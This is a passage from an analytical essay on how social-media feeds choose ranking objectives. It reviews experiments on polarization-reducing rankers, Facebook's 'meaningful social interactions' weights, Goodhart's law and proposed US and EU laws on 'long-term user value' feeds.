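| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
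| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations overall. The gap between the parties averaged about 40 points on a 100-point warmth scale and shrank by about 1.5 points, though this result alone narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-point drop to two and a half years of rising polarization in the US. It is also similar in size to the effect Piccardi and colleagues found in their ten-day experiment on X.

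About half of the improvement came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. The measure is the gap between a reader's feelings towards the two parties, so it improves equally whether she warms to the other party or cools towards her own. People who worry about political violence may accept that, but those who want people to trust each other more may not. General trust in other people, a secondary measure, did rise by 1.7 points out of 100.

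Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization but the worst effect on users' reported experience, so a company's decision to launch it would depend on which measure it used. A company that used both would have to decide how much it would let users' experience worsen for a given reduction in hostility. The ranker Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic seems to avoid this tradeoff, since its effect on experience was small and not significant, but the study was too small to reliably distinguish the rankers' effects on polarization.

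Nobody knows why users' experience got worse. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that it may be because the rankers did not go through a cycle of user testing first, or because more news about the other side is depressing. The two rankers with the worst results also added posts from accounts that people did not follow.

The evidence that experience got worse is stronger than the evidence that polarization fell. The team registered ten main outcomes in advance, and testing that many gives a fair chance of at least one false positive. A common correction for this would require a p-value below 0.005. Judging by the published standard errors, the p-value is about 0.02 for the fall in polarization and about 0.002 for the fall in experience. The organisers had planned to correct for multiple comparisons, according to Prosocial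 Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, but the paper's significance levels appear uncorrected. It is somewhat reassuring that all five estimates for polarization are in the same direction.

The overall figures for time need care because they are almost identical to the supplement's figures for the two Perspective-based rankers alone. A plain average of the five rankers would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The overall figures probably match those two rankers because the analysis compares people who started on the same day, and it gave most of the control group their start date, a month before the other rankers began. Even so, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic raised daily time on X by about 16%, so a platform can apparently make its feed less hostile without losing use.

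### Who stayed, and how little of their use changed

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 16,823 completed the first survey, 5,700 completed the one just before the election and 3,739 completed the last one in January. The plan registered in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) had set an upper limit of 12,000 for the last survey. Many people removed the extension within days, and the 9,386 participants are those who kept it for at least a week. Only 53% of them answered at least one of the two later surveys, so the findings about attitudes come from roughly half the sample.

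People dropped out at nearly the same rate in every group, which protects the comparison between groups. But those who remained may not have been typical, since they were willing to let researchers rearrange their feeds for a few dollars, and 62% were Democrats or leaned that way. The last survey came only three to four months after the rankers started, although the experiment lasted six months.

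The extension worked only in a desktop browser, where participants spent around ten minutes a day on the three sites. About half of them reported using social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total, so for many, most of the social media they saw stayed the same. A platform that applied the same ranking to its phone app might see larger effects.

Adoption by a platform would also change what creators gain from posting, which no browser extension can do. The organisers expect this to help because journalists and politicians would adapt to a ranking that favours constructive posts. They might, but creators could also learn to produce whatever the classifiers reward. For example, a partisan could score well by adding a personal story and a question to an attack.

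### A calmer feed on Bluesky

Bluesky lets anyone build a feed, so William Brady and colleagues could test their own without altering a platform's feed from outside. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third, which they call "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific users.

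Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Users of the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed had less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Their posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

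In the study by Brady and colleagues, civility and enjoyment improved together, unlike in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The different baselines may explain this. In the Challenge, Stray and colleagues compared their rankers with the feeds of large platforms, which have been adding quality terms to their ranking for years. Brady and colleagues compared theirs with an engagement ranker they had built for the study, which may have been easier to improve on.

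It is also unclear whether the diversified ranker was designed to reduce toxicity or did so as a side effect. Northwestern describes it as lowering the probability of toxic posts, which would make the fall in toxicity an intended result. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, says the ranker only reduced the prominence of the loudest accounts and made no judgement about content. If so, the result is more interesting, because a rule about accounts would have made the feed more civil without anyone defining civility.

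### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had already tried a social objective on all its users. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which Zuckerberg presented as a way to prioritise "personal connection", according to Gizmodo. MSI was meant to capture worthwhile exchanges between people, and Facebook measured them with a points system.

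Documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021) show that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company weighted reactions more heavily than likes because it took them as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression. Under these weights, an argument of 100 substantial comments would earn an article 3,000 points, three times as many as 1,000 likes.

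Facebook put the first version of MSI together in little more than a month. CNN quotes an internal note about how hard it was to use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment in that time. A spokeswoman replied that significant research had gone into MSI and that Facebook had tested several versions before launch.

Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the change rewarded division. BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. A 2019 report cited by Nieman Lab found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. According to the News Media Alliance, a trade body for publishers,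 Facebook employees warned in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. Facebook's spokesman answered that political divisions had been growing for decades and that its ranking was not to blame.

Publishers had a financial interest in complaining, and a high share of toxic posts among reshares does not show how much of that toxicity MSI caused. The employees' warnings are stronger evidence because they criticized their own company's policy. Together, these accounts are good evidence that MSI rewarded quarrels, but they do not measure its effect.

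Facebook's own surveys found little effect on satisfaction or well-being. In a 2018 holdout test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, MSI raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. The survey of 100,000 people found no change in general well-being. But both groups in a holdout test are shown posts from the same supply. If BuzzFeed published more provocative articles because of MSI, people on the old ranking could see them too, and the comparison would miss that harm.

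By 2021 Facebook had stopped ranking political posts higher for being likely to get comments or shares. Two other platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had also changed their weights for political and health content.

### Why pursuing a proxy can break it

A long comment may be a fair sign of a meaningful exchange, but it can stop being one once a ranking system rewards long comments. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it can happen in several ways.

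Even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the ranking, a ranker picks posts partly for the errors in their scores. Suppose a post's score is the sum of its true value and an error, which are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. Posts that score 3 then have an average true value of 1.5 and an average error of 1.5. The top-scoring posts are still better than the rest on average, but their true value averages only half their score. The result is worse when the error is itself harmful, for example when a post scores well because angry people filled its comment thread.

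Creators then make the problem worse by producing more of what scores well. Facebook measured the correlation between comments and value in 2017, before anyone had a reason to provoke comments, so the result could not show how the two would relate once people did.

An objective can also fail by leaving out something readers value. Suppose a feed has 100 places, divided between posts that start conversations and posts that inform. Readers value both, with diminishing returns, so let welfare be the square root of the number of conversation posts plus the square root of the number of informative posts. The ranking objective counts only conversation posts.

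| Conversation posts | Informative posts | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the company tested an increase from 10 conversation posts in the feed to 50, it would see the objective and welfare rise together, and might take this as proof that its proxy works. If it kept adding conversation posts, the welfare gain would be gone at 90 posts, and at 100 readers would be worse off than at the start.

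Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They assume that a person values several goods, that more of each is always better, and that limited resources force a trade-off between them. If the objective omits even one good, a system that pursues the objective far enough will drive the omitted goods to their lowest possible levels, because any resources spent on them could raise the objective instead. Welfare can then fall without limit, provided that losses of the omitted goods eventually outweigh the gains in the others. In the example above, welfare stops falling at 10 because a feed can't have fewer than zero informative posts, but users' trust in one another may have no such minimum.

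The theorem does not imply that every incomplete objective does harm. A company that stopped at 50 conversation posts would have benefited its readers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the harm. The system can hold the goods left out of its objective at their existing levels, which resembles the penalty Tabibian and colleagues used for departing from the old ranking. Or people can keep revising the objective as the omitted goods run short, provided they notice in time.

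The theorem also assumes a trade-off between goods, which may not hold for a badly tuned feed. The gains in time spent on X suggest that a feed can sometimes improve one thing without giving up another. Add News fits the theorem's pattern better, since its definition of a good feed left out whether people enjoyed it, and their experience got worse. But the ranker made one limited change and did not pursue an objective indefinitely, so the experiment does not test the theorem. The danger would grow if a platform tuned its weights month after month to reduce measured polarization, because the easiest way to lower that measure might be to make people dislike their own party.

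### Reading a result of "no effect"

Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or news knowledge. The table shows the range of effects on each outcome that is compatible with the data, given as 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome, all five rankers | Estimate (SD) | Compatible range (SD) |
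|---|---|---|
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to +0.034 |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 | −0.043 to +0.067 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to +0.055 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to +0.066 |

The result for well-being rules out a benefit as large as the 0.09 standard deviations that people gained by leaving Facebook for four weeks, but not one as large as the published effect on polarization. For news knowledge, a gain more than twice that size could have gone undetected, so the finding of "no effect on news knowledge" is mostly inconclusive.

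The quiz may have failed to detect what people learned. Each survey included only five headlines, although the organisers had originally planned ten, and they came from the top political stories of the previous two weeks. Add News, the only ranker designed to teach people something, chose stories similar to what each person already saw. Someone whose feed was full of football may therefore have learned about football, which a quiz on political news would not measure.

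Well-being has a similar problem. The questionnaire asks, among other things, whether people have woken up feeling fresh and rested, which ten minutes a day of rearranged posts is unlikely to change. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within one to six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, for example, reports of unfavourable comparison with others fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change.

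Experiments sometimes find no effect because of the comparison they make. In Meta's 2020 experiments with chronological feeds, researchers found no effect on political attitudes, and many readers concluded that the algorithms had little political influence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation. In 2023 they randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

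Switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction among the 1,206 participants who had previously used the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on the opinions of the 3,759 who were already using it. This second group was three times as large, so sample size cannot explain the difference.

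The likely explanation is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Users who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in their chronological feeds. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for users who had never switched. An experiment that turns off an algorithm after years of use may therefore show no effect even if the algorithm had a lasting influence. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ in ways they could not measure.

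Neither switch changed affective polarization or well-being. Several rankers designed by researchers have reduced polarization, so the measure evidently can change. The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge think Meta's experiments found no effect because they tested the wrong changes. This explanation is compatible with the one from Gauthier and colleagues.

A company can make a null result more useful by deciding before the test how large an effect would matter. The data from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge make a loss in well-being of 0.05 standard deviations unlikely, which gives some reassurance to a company that would reject a ranker for a loss of that size. The data do not rule out a loss of 0.02, so a company with that stricter threshold would need a study with several times as many people.

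## Who decides the definition: companies, users, publics and lawmakers

In each of the live tests, the people who built the ranker also decided what counted as a better feed. Neither the people whose feeds changed nor the people the posts were about had a vote. Companies make this choice for almost every large feed today, but individual users, the public or lawmakers could make it instead. Whoever decides, the people affected need a reason to accept the decision, engineers need a definition they can compute, and outsiders need one they can check.

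### Companies

Companies are best placed to write a definition that works because they hold the data, can test changes on millions of people and can adjust a ranking weight within weeks. But outsiders see little of what companies decide. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires companies to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems. When Moehring and colleagues examined these disclosures in early 2025, most listed the signals a system used but not which mattered most. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about relative importance, and both gave engagement signals the most weight. No platform disclosed the targets it used to judge the teams that design its ranking.

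X has since gone much further by publishing its weights. An outsider can use them to calculate how a predicted reply affects a post's score, but cannot tell whether X chose that weight because it raised viewing time, reduced complaints or did something else. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish their team targets, which can affect employees' pay. They would be alarmed if a platform listed only engagement targets year after year. They recommend that independent auditors check the published targets, since a company could easily give its staff different ones.

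Disclosure still gives nobody outside the company any power over the objective. The freedom to leave, which a company can point to when people dislike its definition, is a weak substitute for that power. The students in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues on average wanted everyone to leave TikTok but didn't want to leave alone. Nor does the freedom to leave help a shopkeeper who has never had an account and finds a rumour about herself spreading on the service.

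### Users

If people have different ideas of a good life, letting each user choose an objective seems the fairest way to define welfare. Most platforms already have some controls, such as buttons for hiding a post, filters for unwanted words and a choice between feeds, but typically only a few per cent of people use them. Moehring and colleagues cite evidence that the controls are hard to find and often appear to have little or no effect on the feed, so people who give up on them may have good reason to.

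Most users therefore get whatever the platform has set as the default. In a test of hiding like counts, 0.72% of users hid them when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. If the two groups were otherwise alike, fewer than 1% wanted the counts hidden enough to change a setting, 65% wanted them visible enough to change one, and about 34% would have kept either default, so whoever set it would be deciding for them. Neither figure shows how many people would prefer hidden counts if they thought about it.

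Moehring and colleagues suggest asking people for their preferences when they sign up or after a major change to the feed. They also note that some users want to control individual posts, while others would rather make one broad choice, such as seeing less about weight loss.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a more ambitious control, in which users set a weight for each of various human values, such as tradition or concern for others. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users produced feeds that reflected the values they chose and differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds.

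Such settings don't determine which values a post expresses, and readers often disagree about that. Suppose Ruth, the user who follows the war every night, gives "caring" a weight of 1 and "power" a weight of −1. Her feed includes a photograph of soldiers handing out food. One reader scores it 4 for caring and 1 for power, which gives a total of 3. Another sees propaganda and scores it 1 for caring and 4 for power, which gives −3. With the same settings, the photograph could be at the top or the bottom of Ruth's feed, depending on whose scores are used. A model could learn how Ruth herself reads posts, but she would have to rate many first.

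Personal settings are also a poor way to control harm to other people. Someone who enjoys insulting posts can ask for more of them, and the people those posts insult cannot change that user's feed. Heavy readers of dubious websites could likewise choose to keep seeing them. Users have a strong claim to decide what is good for themselves, but a much weaker one to decide how much abuse or falsehood others should put up with.

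### The public

A citizens' assembly could represent both users and people who don't use the platform. Organisers select a group of ordinary people, usually partly at random, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests that platforms could use small groups of users in this way to decide what a feed should aim for, then apply the results to everyone.

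In 2022 Meta worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, to bring together about 250 Facebook users from five countries to discuss what the company should do about misleading posts on climate change. This was a real attempt to consult the public on a hard case, since definitions of misinformation differ most over misleading posts. But Meta chose the question and remained free to ignore the answer. The group also excluded people who don't use Facebook, although climate policy affects them too.

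An assembly could compare feeds and leave the arithmetic to engineers, since it would make little sense to ask members whether civility should have a weight of 0.8 or 1.1. In the earlier example with a rant, a debate and an explainer, the debate ranks first only if the civility weight is between 0.6 and 1.5. If members preferred the feed led by the debate, their choice would narrow the weight to that range, and further comparisons could narrow it more. Members could also say whether they would accept a result like that of Add News, which reduced polarization but worsened people's reported experience.

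An assembly that mirrors the population can still overlook minorities. If 2% of the population belongs to a group that suffers a particular kind of abuse, an assembly of 250 will have about five members from it. Organisers can invite more, but they must then decide how much representation each group gets, as a designer does when choosing a jury to define toxicity.

A public body can also choose how to judge a feed without controlling the ranker. Moehring and colleagues point out that regulators in Britain and Australia already run regular surveys of people's experiences online. These surveys need no data from the platforms. If a regulator asked users of every service whether they regretted the time they spent there, a company could not improve its result by choosing an easier question, although it could still argue that the question was bad.

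### Lawmakers and "long-term user value"

In the United States, the most developed attempt to put a better ranking objective into law began with a 2025 report by Moehring and colleagues. They proposed requiring American platforms to offer adults at least one feed designed for long-term user value. Minors would get such a feed by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform knew too little about what was valuable to them. They recommended a long-term-value default for everyone only in their guidance for other countries, where companies have different speech protections.

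The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill*, a text that state lawmakers can adapt, would go further and require that default for users of all ages. It defines long-term user value as "outcomes that align with individual users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", and it counts only those that users express through "high-value data". The table applies the bill's definitions to some common kinds of evidence.

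| Evidence | Does it count? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Watching, commenting, sharing, liking or disliking | No | Some comments are better evidence of value than a hurried survey answer |
| A survey answer | Yes | The wording affects the result |
| The platform's prediction of a survey answer | Yes | The prediction may come mainly from engagement |
| A setting | Yes | Few people change settings |
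| A search | Yes | People also search on impulse |
| Following an account | Apparently not | The institute elsewhere suggests using it when better data is missing |
| Clicking "not interested" | Unclear | It is an explicit choice, but also a sign of disapproval of a post, which the bill counts as engagement |

The third row matters most in practice. Meta's survey model for Reels relies mainly on predictions of what a viewer will do, so a platform could comply with the bill while still using engagement to estimate nearly everything it ranks by. This would not necessarily be evasion, because the survey answers determine what the model infers from the behaviour, but engagement and value are less separate than the definitions suggest.

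Counting searches also has a drawback. A user with an eating disorder who searches for extreme diets is giving the platform "high-value data", even if she wishes she could stop. Because the definition is based on deliberative preferences, a platform could reasonably disregard the search, but it would have to judge which of her explicit requests she had thought about.

The bill also lets the platform choose the metric, requiring it to configure its feed to maximise "one or more" of the metrics that it uses to measure long-term user value. This flexibility is reasonable because a video service and a professional network may be valuable in different ways, but it also lets a company choose an easy metric. A platform could use the survey question about returning that Bakhshi and colleagues favoured. Because the question is about the future and the answers are survey data, the company could argue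 that it complies while still pursuing retention. A regulator could object that expecting to return is not the same as wanting to, and the bill's wording gives some support for that objection.

A company might also give a survey term too little weight to change the ranking. In the earlier survey example, the wedding photographs had an engagement score of 0.207 and a predicted survey answer of 0.80, while the insulting election post had 0.317 and 0.20. With a weight of 0.01 on the survey answer, the election post still ranks higher, with a score of 0.319 against 0.215. The photographs rank higher only when the weight exceeds about 0.18.

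A court might find that such a token term doesn't "maximize" anything. But if courts took that word literally, a platform's formula couldn't penalize insults or false claims that readers don't mind. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since the bill lets regulators exempt from its testing rules some changes that prevent direct harm. The definition covers only what individual users want for themselves, so it offers little help with civility or misinformation when the harm falls on someone else.

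The bill would require platforms to list the inputs to each recommender system, group the weights into quartiles by importance and publish their team targets every year. These disclosures could expose a poor choice. Moehring and colleagues proposed quartiles because raw weights are hard to interpret and companies may claim them as trade secrets. But quartiles can hide large changes in the weights. Suppose a formula has eight terms, and the top quartile contains replies, with a weight of 40, and predicted survey answers, with a weight of 20. If the company doubles the weight on replies to 80, the disclosure stays the same.

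Platforms would also have to measure their metrics in holdouts of at least twelve months, publish the results and pay for an independent audit. An auditor could establish that a company had measured its metric correctly, but the bill doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the metric was worth measuring. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's explanation of the concept recommends that outsiders survey users about regret as a check. The model bill doesn't require these surveys, though a regulator might be able to add guidance on metrics through its general power to make rules.

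### What happened to the bills

A Republican senator introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) in February. It copies the model bill's definition and its default for all users. It would take effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have until 2028 to write the rules for holdouts. PRIA's tracking page, *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026), shows that a second Republican joined as a sponsor in April and that the bill had a committee deadline of 15 May. The page lists no votes.

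In March 2026, Democrats in the Minnesota Legislature introduced *SF 4380* and a matching House bill. The Senate version has nearly the same definition and would entitle users to $5,000 per violation, or their actual losses if higher. If a court found one violation for each of a million users, the damages would come to $5 billion. Damages that large would make companies take the law seriously, but would also give them a reason to choose whichever metric was easiest to defend in court.

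LegiScan's *MN HF3980* (2026) lists no action on the House version after it was introduced and sent to a committee. The Legislature adjourned on 18 May at the end of its two-year term, according to the Minnesota Corn Growers Association's *State legislative update* (2026). Supporters will presumably have to start again with new bills.

Lawmakers in both states passed measures about children instead. Minnesota's law bans infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications on children's accounts, and children under 16 will need a parent's consent for an account (Griffith, 2026, *Walz signs bill enacting social media guardrails for Minnesota children*). The Illinois legislature passed limits on how companies can target feeds to children, according to NPR Illinois' *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children* (2026).

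| Measure | Main requirement for feeds | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3454 | Long-term user value by default | No recorded vote by late May 2026 |
| Minnesota SF 4380 and HF 3980 | Long-term user value by default | Not passed before the term ended in May 2026 |
| Alabama HB 171 | Disclosure of inputs and weights, and respect for users' stated preferences | Introduced in early 2026 |
| Minnesota HF 4138 | No infinite scrolling or autoplay for children | Signed on 26 May 2026 |
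| New York SAFE for Kids Act | No personalised feeds for minors without parental consent | Due to take effect on 25 January 2027 |

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026) welcomes the Alabama bill as a step beyond laws against "addictive feeds", although the bill doesn't set an objective. The American measures enacted so far restrict features or data, or require disclosure. A 2024 Minnesota law, for example, requires platforms to disclose how they weigh content quality and users' explicit preferences against engagement, and to report experiments on more than 1,000 users. Lawmakers can more easily agree to restrict a feature, such as autoplay for children, than agree on what a platform should recommend.

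### Restricting the data or assessing the risks

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, whose final rules were published in July 2026, regulates feeds without defining a better one. A feed counts as "addictive" if it selects or orders posts using information persistently associated with the user or device, or the user's earlier interactions with posts, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026). The law covers platforms where such feeds account for at least 20% of monthly active users' time. Without a parent's consent, minors will by default see posts only from accounts they have chosen, in a set order such as newest first, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026). The state can seek up to $5,000 per violation.

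Defining an "addictive feed" by the data it uses is far easier to enforce than a standard based on long-term user value, because an inspector can check the data without knowing what is good for a fifteen-year-old. But the definition doesn't depend on what the ranker is trying to achieve. Suppose the fifteen-year-old says in a survey that science videos are worth her time and diet videos are not. If she expressly asks for science videos, the platform may recommend them. If it uses her past answers to predict which other videos she would find worthwhile, it seems to be running an "addictive feed", even if the prediction is right and she spends less time on the app.

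The permitted chronological feed also favours some accounts over others. It rewards those that post constantly, as Moehring and colleagues note, and does nothing about hostile or false posts from accounts a teenager already follows. The teenager may have followed those accounts because of earlier recommendations, an effect Gauthier and colleagues found on X. The strongest argument for New York's approach is that it limits a company's ability to use a child's behaviour to hold her attention, even before anyone agrees on a measure of welfare.

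The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to civic discourse, elections, public health and people's physical and mental well-being, among other things. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to those risks, take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Because the law covers risks to civic discourse, a platform can't meet its duty just by showing that its users are satisfied.

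The law doesn't supply a formula for well-being or civic discourse, so companies still start by choosing their own measures, but they have to justify the choice to auditors and to the European Commission, which can investigate and fine them. For misinformation, a company's account can also be compared with some outside evidence, such as Science Feedback's prevalence figures. Measures of well-being are much less developed, so a platform's report that a ranking change had no detectable effect on it may mean little.

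### Paternalism, free speech and bias

Critics of these laws argue that the government should not decide how people spend their time. The industry-funded Disruptive Competition Project makes this argument about a Minnesota proposal for daily limits on engagement, adding that isolated people may depend on social media. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and X, calls the choice of a child's feed "a family decision, not a state one" and says that parents already have the tools they need.

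The objection of paternalism is strongest against a fixed time limit, which treats a lonely person's conversations and another person's regretted scrolling alike. It is weaker against New York's law, which changes only the default and leaves the final decision to parents. Long-term user value is less paternalistic still, since it relies on what users say they want, but it does assume that what people say on reflection should take priority over what they do in the moment. The popularity of optional time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that many users accept that judgement for themselves.

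NetChoice also sued in federal court on 23 November 2026 to challenge New York's rules on free-speech grounds. It argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and that age checks burden adults, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). The state says the law addresses how certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, disputes the industry's underlying argument that ordering posts by algorithm is no different from a newspaper editor placing stories.

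American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, fully covers ranking algorithms. Moehring and colleagues recount that in 2024 the Supreme Court left the question open for algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". Later that year, a federal judge in California let the state's limits on minors' feeds go ahead but blocked other parts of the same law. The judge distinguished between parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view, such as moderation decisions, and functional parts, such as optimising for time spent. An appeals court has found that the challenge to the feed limits will probably fail, according to the state attorney general's office, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.

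If that distinction holds, a state may find it easier to restrict ranking by watch time than to require ranking by civility or accuracy, because civility and accuracy scores judge what a post expresses. Another federal court found that California probably violated the First Amendment just by making platforms disclose their policies on categories such as hate speech and misinformation. This legal risk may help explain why the state bills define user value but not civility or misinformation.

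Lawmakers have good reasons for caution beyond the legal ones. A government that adopted Papacharissi's definition of incivility would have to decide which political proposals threaten democracy, and it might well include those of its opponents. Florida and Texas have instead tried to control ranking with laws to stop platforms from disfavouring certain content or accounts. Even neutrally worded laws can affect what people see. When Minnesota considered a bill in 2024 on honouring users' preferences, one critic warned that vague definitions would lead platforms to remove too much and leave a "bland or unvaried" feed, as the Minnesota House of Representatives reported. The bill's sponsor replied that it differed from the laws that courts had struck down. Large damages would make the critic's worry more serious, because a platform would risk much more by showing a doubtful post than by hiding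 it.

Defenders of regulation often reply that current feeds aren't neutral either, and they are right, since someone at a company decided how much each reaction counts. If platforms describe engagement ranking as a neutral record of what users want, it looks less like an editor's judgement, which weakens their claim that it is protected speech. But they can't call it their own judgement and also disclaim responsibility for the values in it.

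But this argument doesn't show that lawmakers should choose the values instead. A newspaper's front page also reflects its editor's values, and few people think the state should therefore choose what goes on it. A court could accept that X's weight for replies is a value judgement and still rule that X is entitled to make it.
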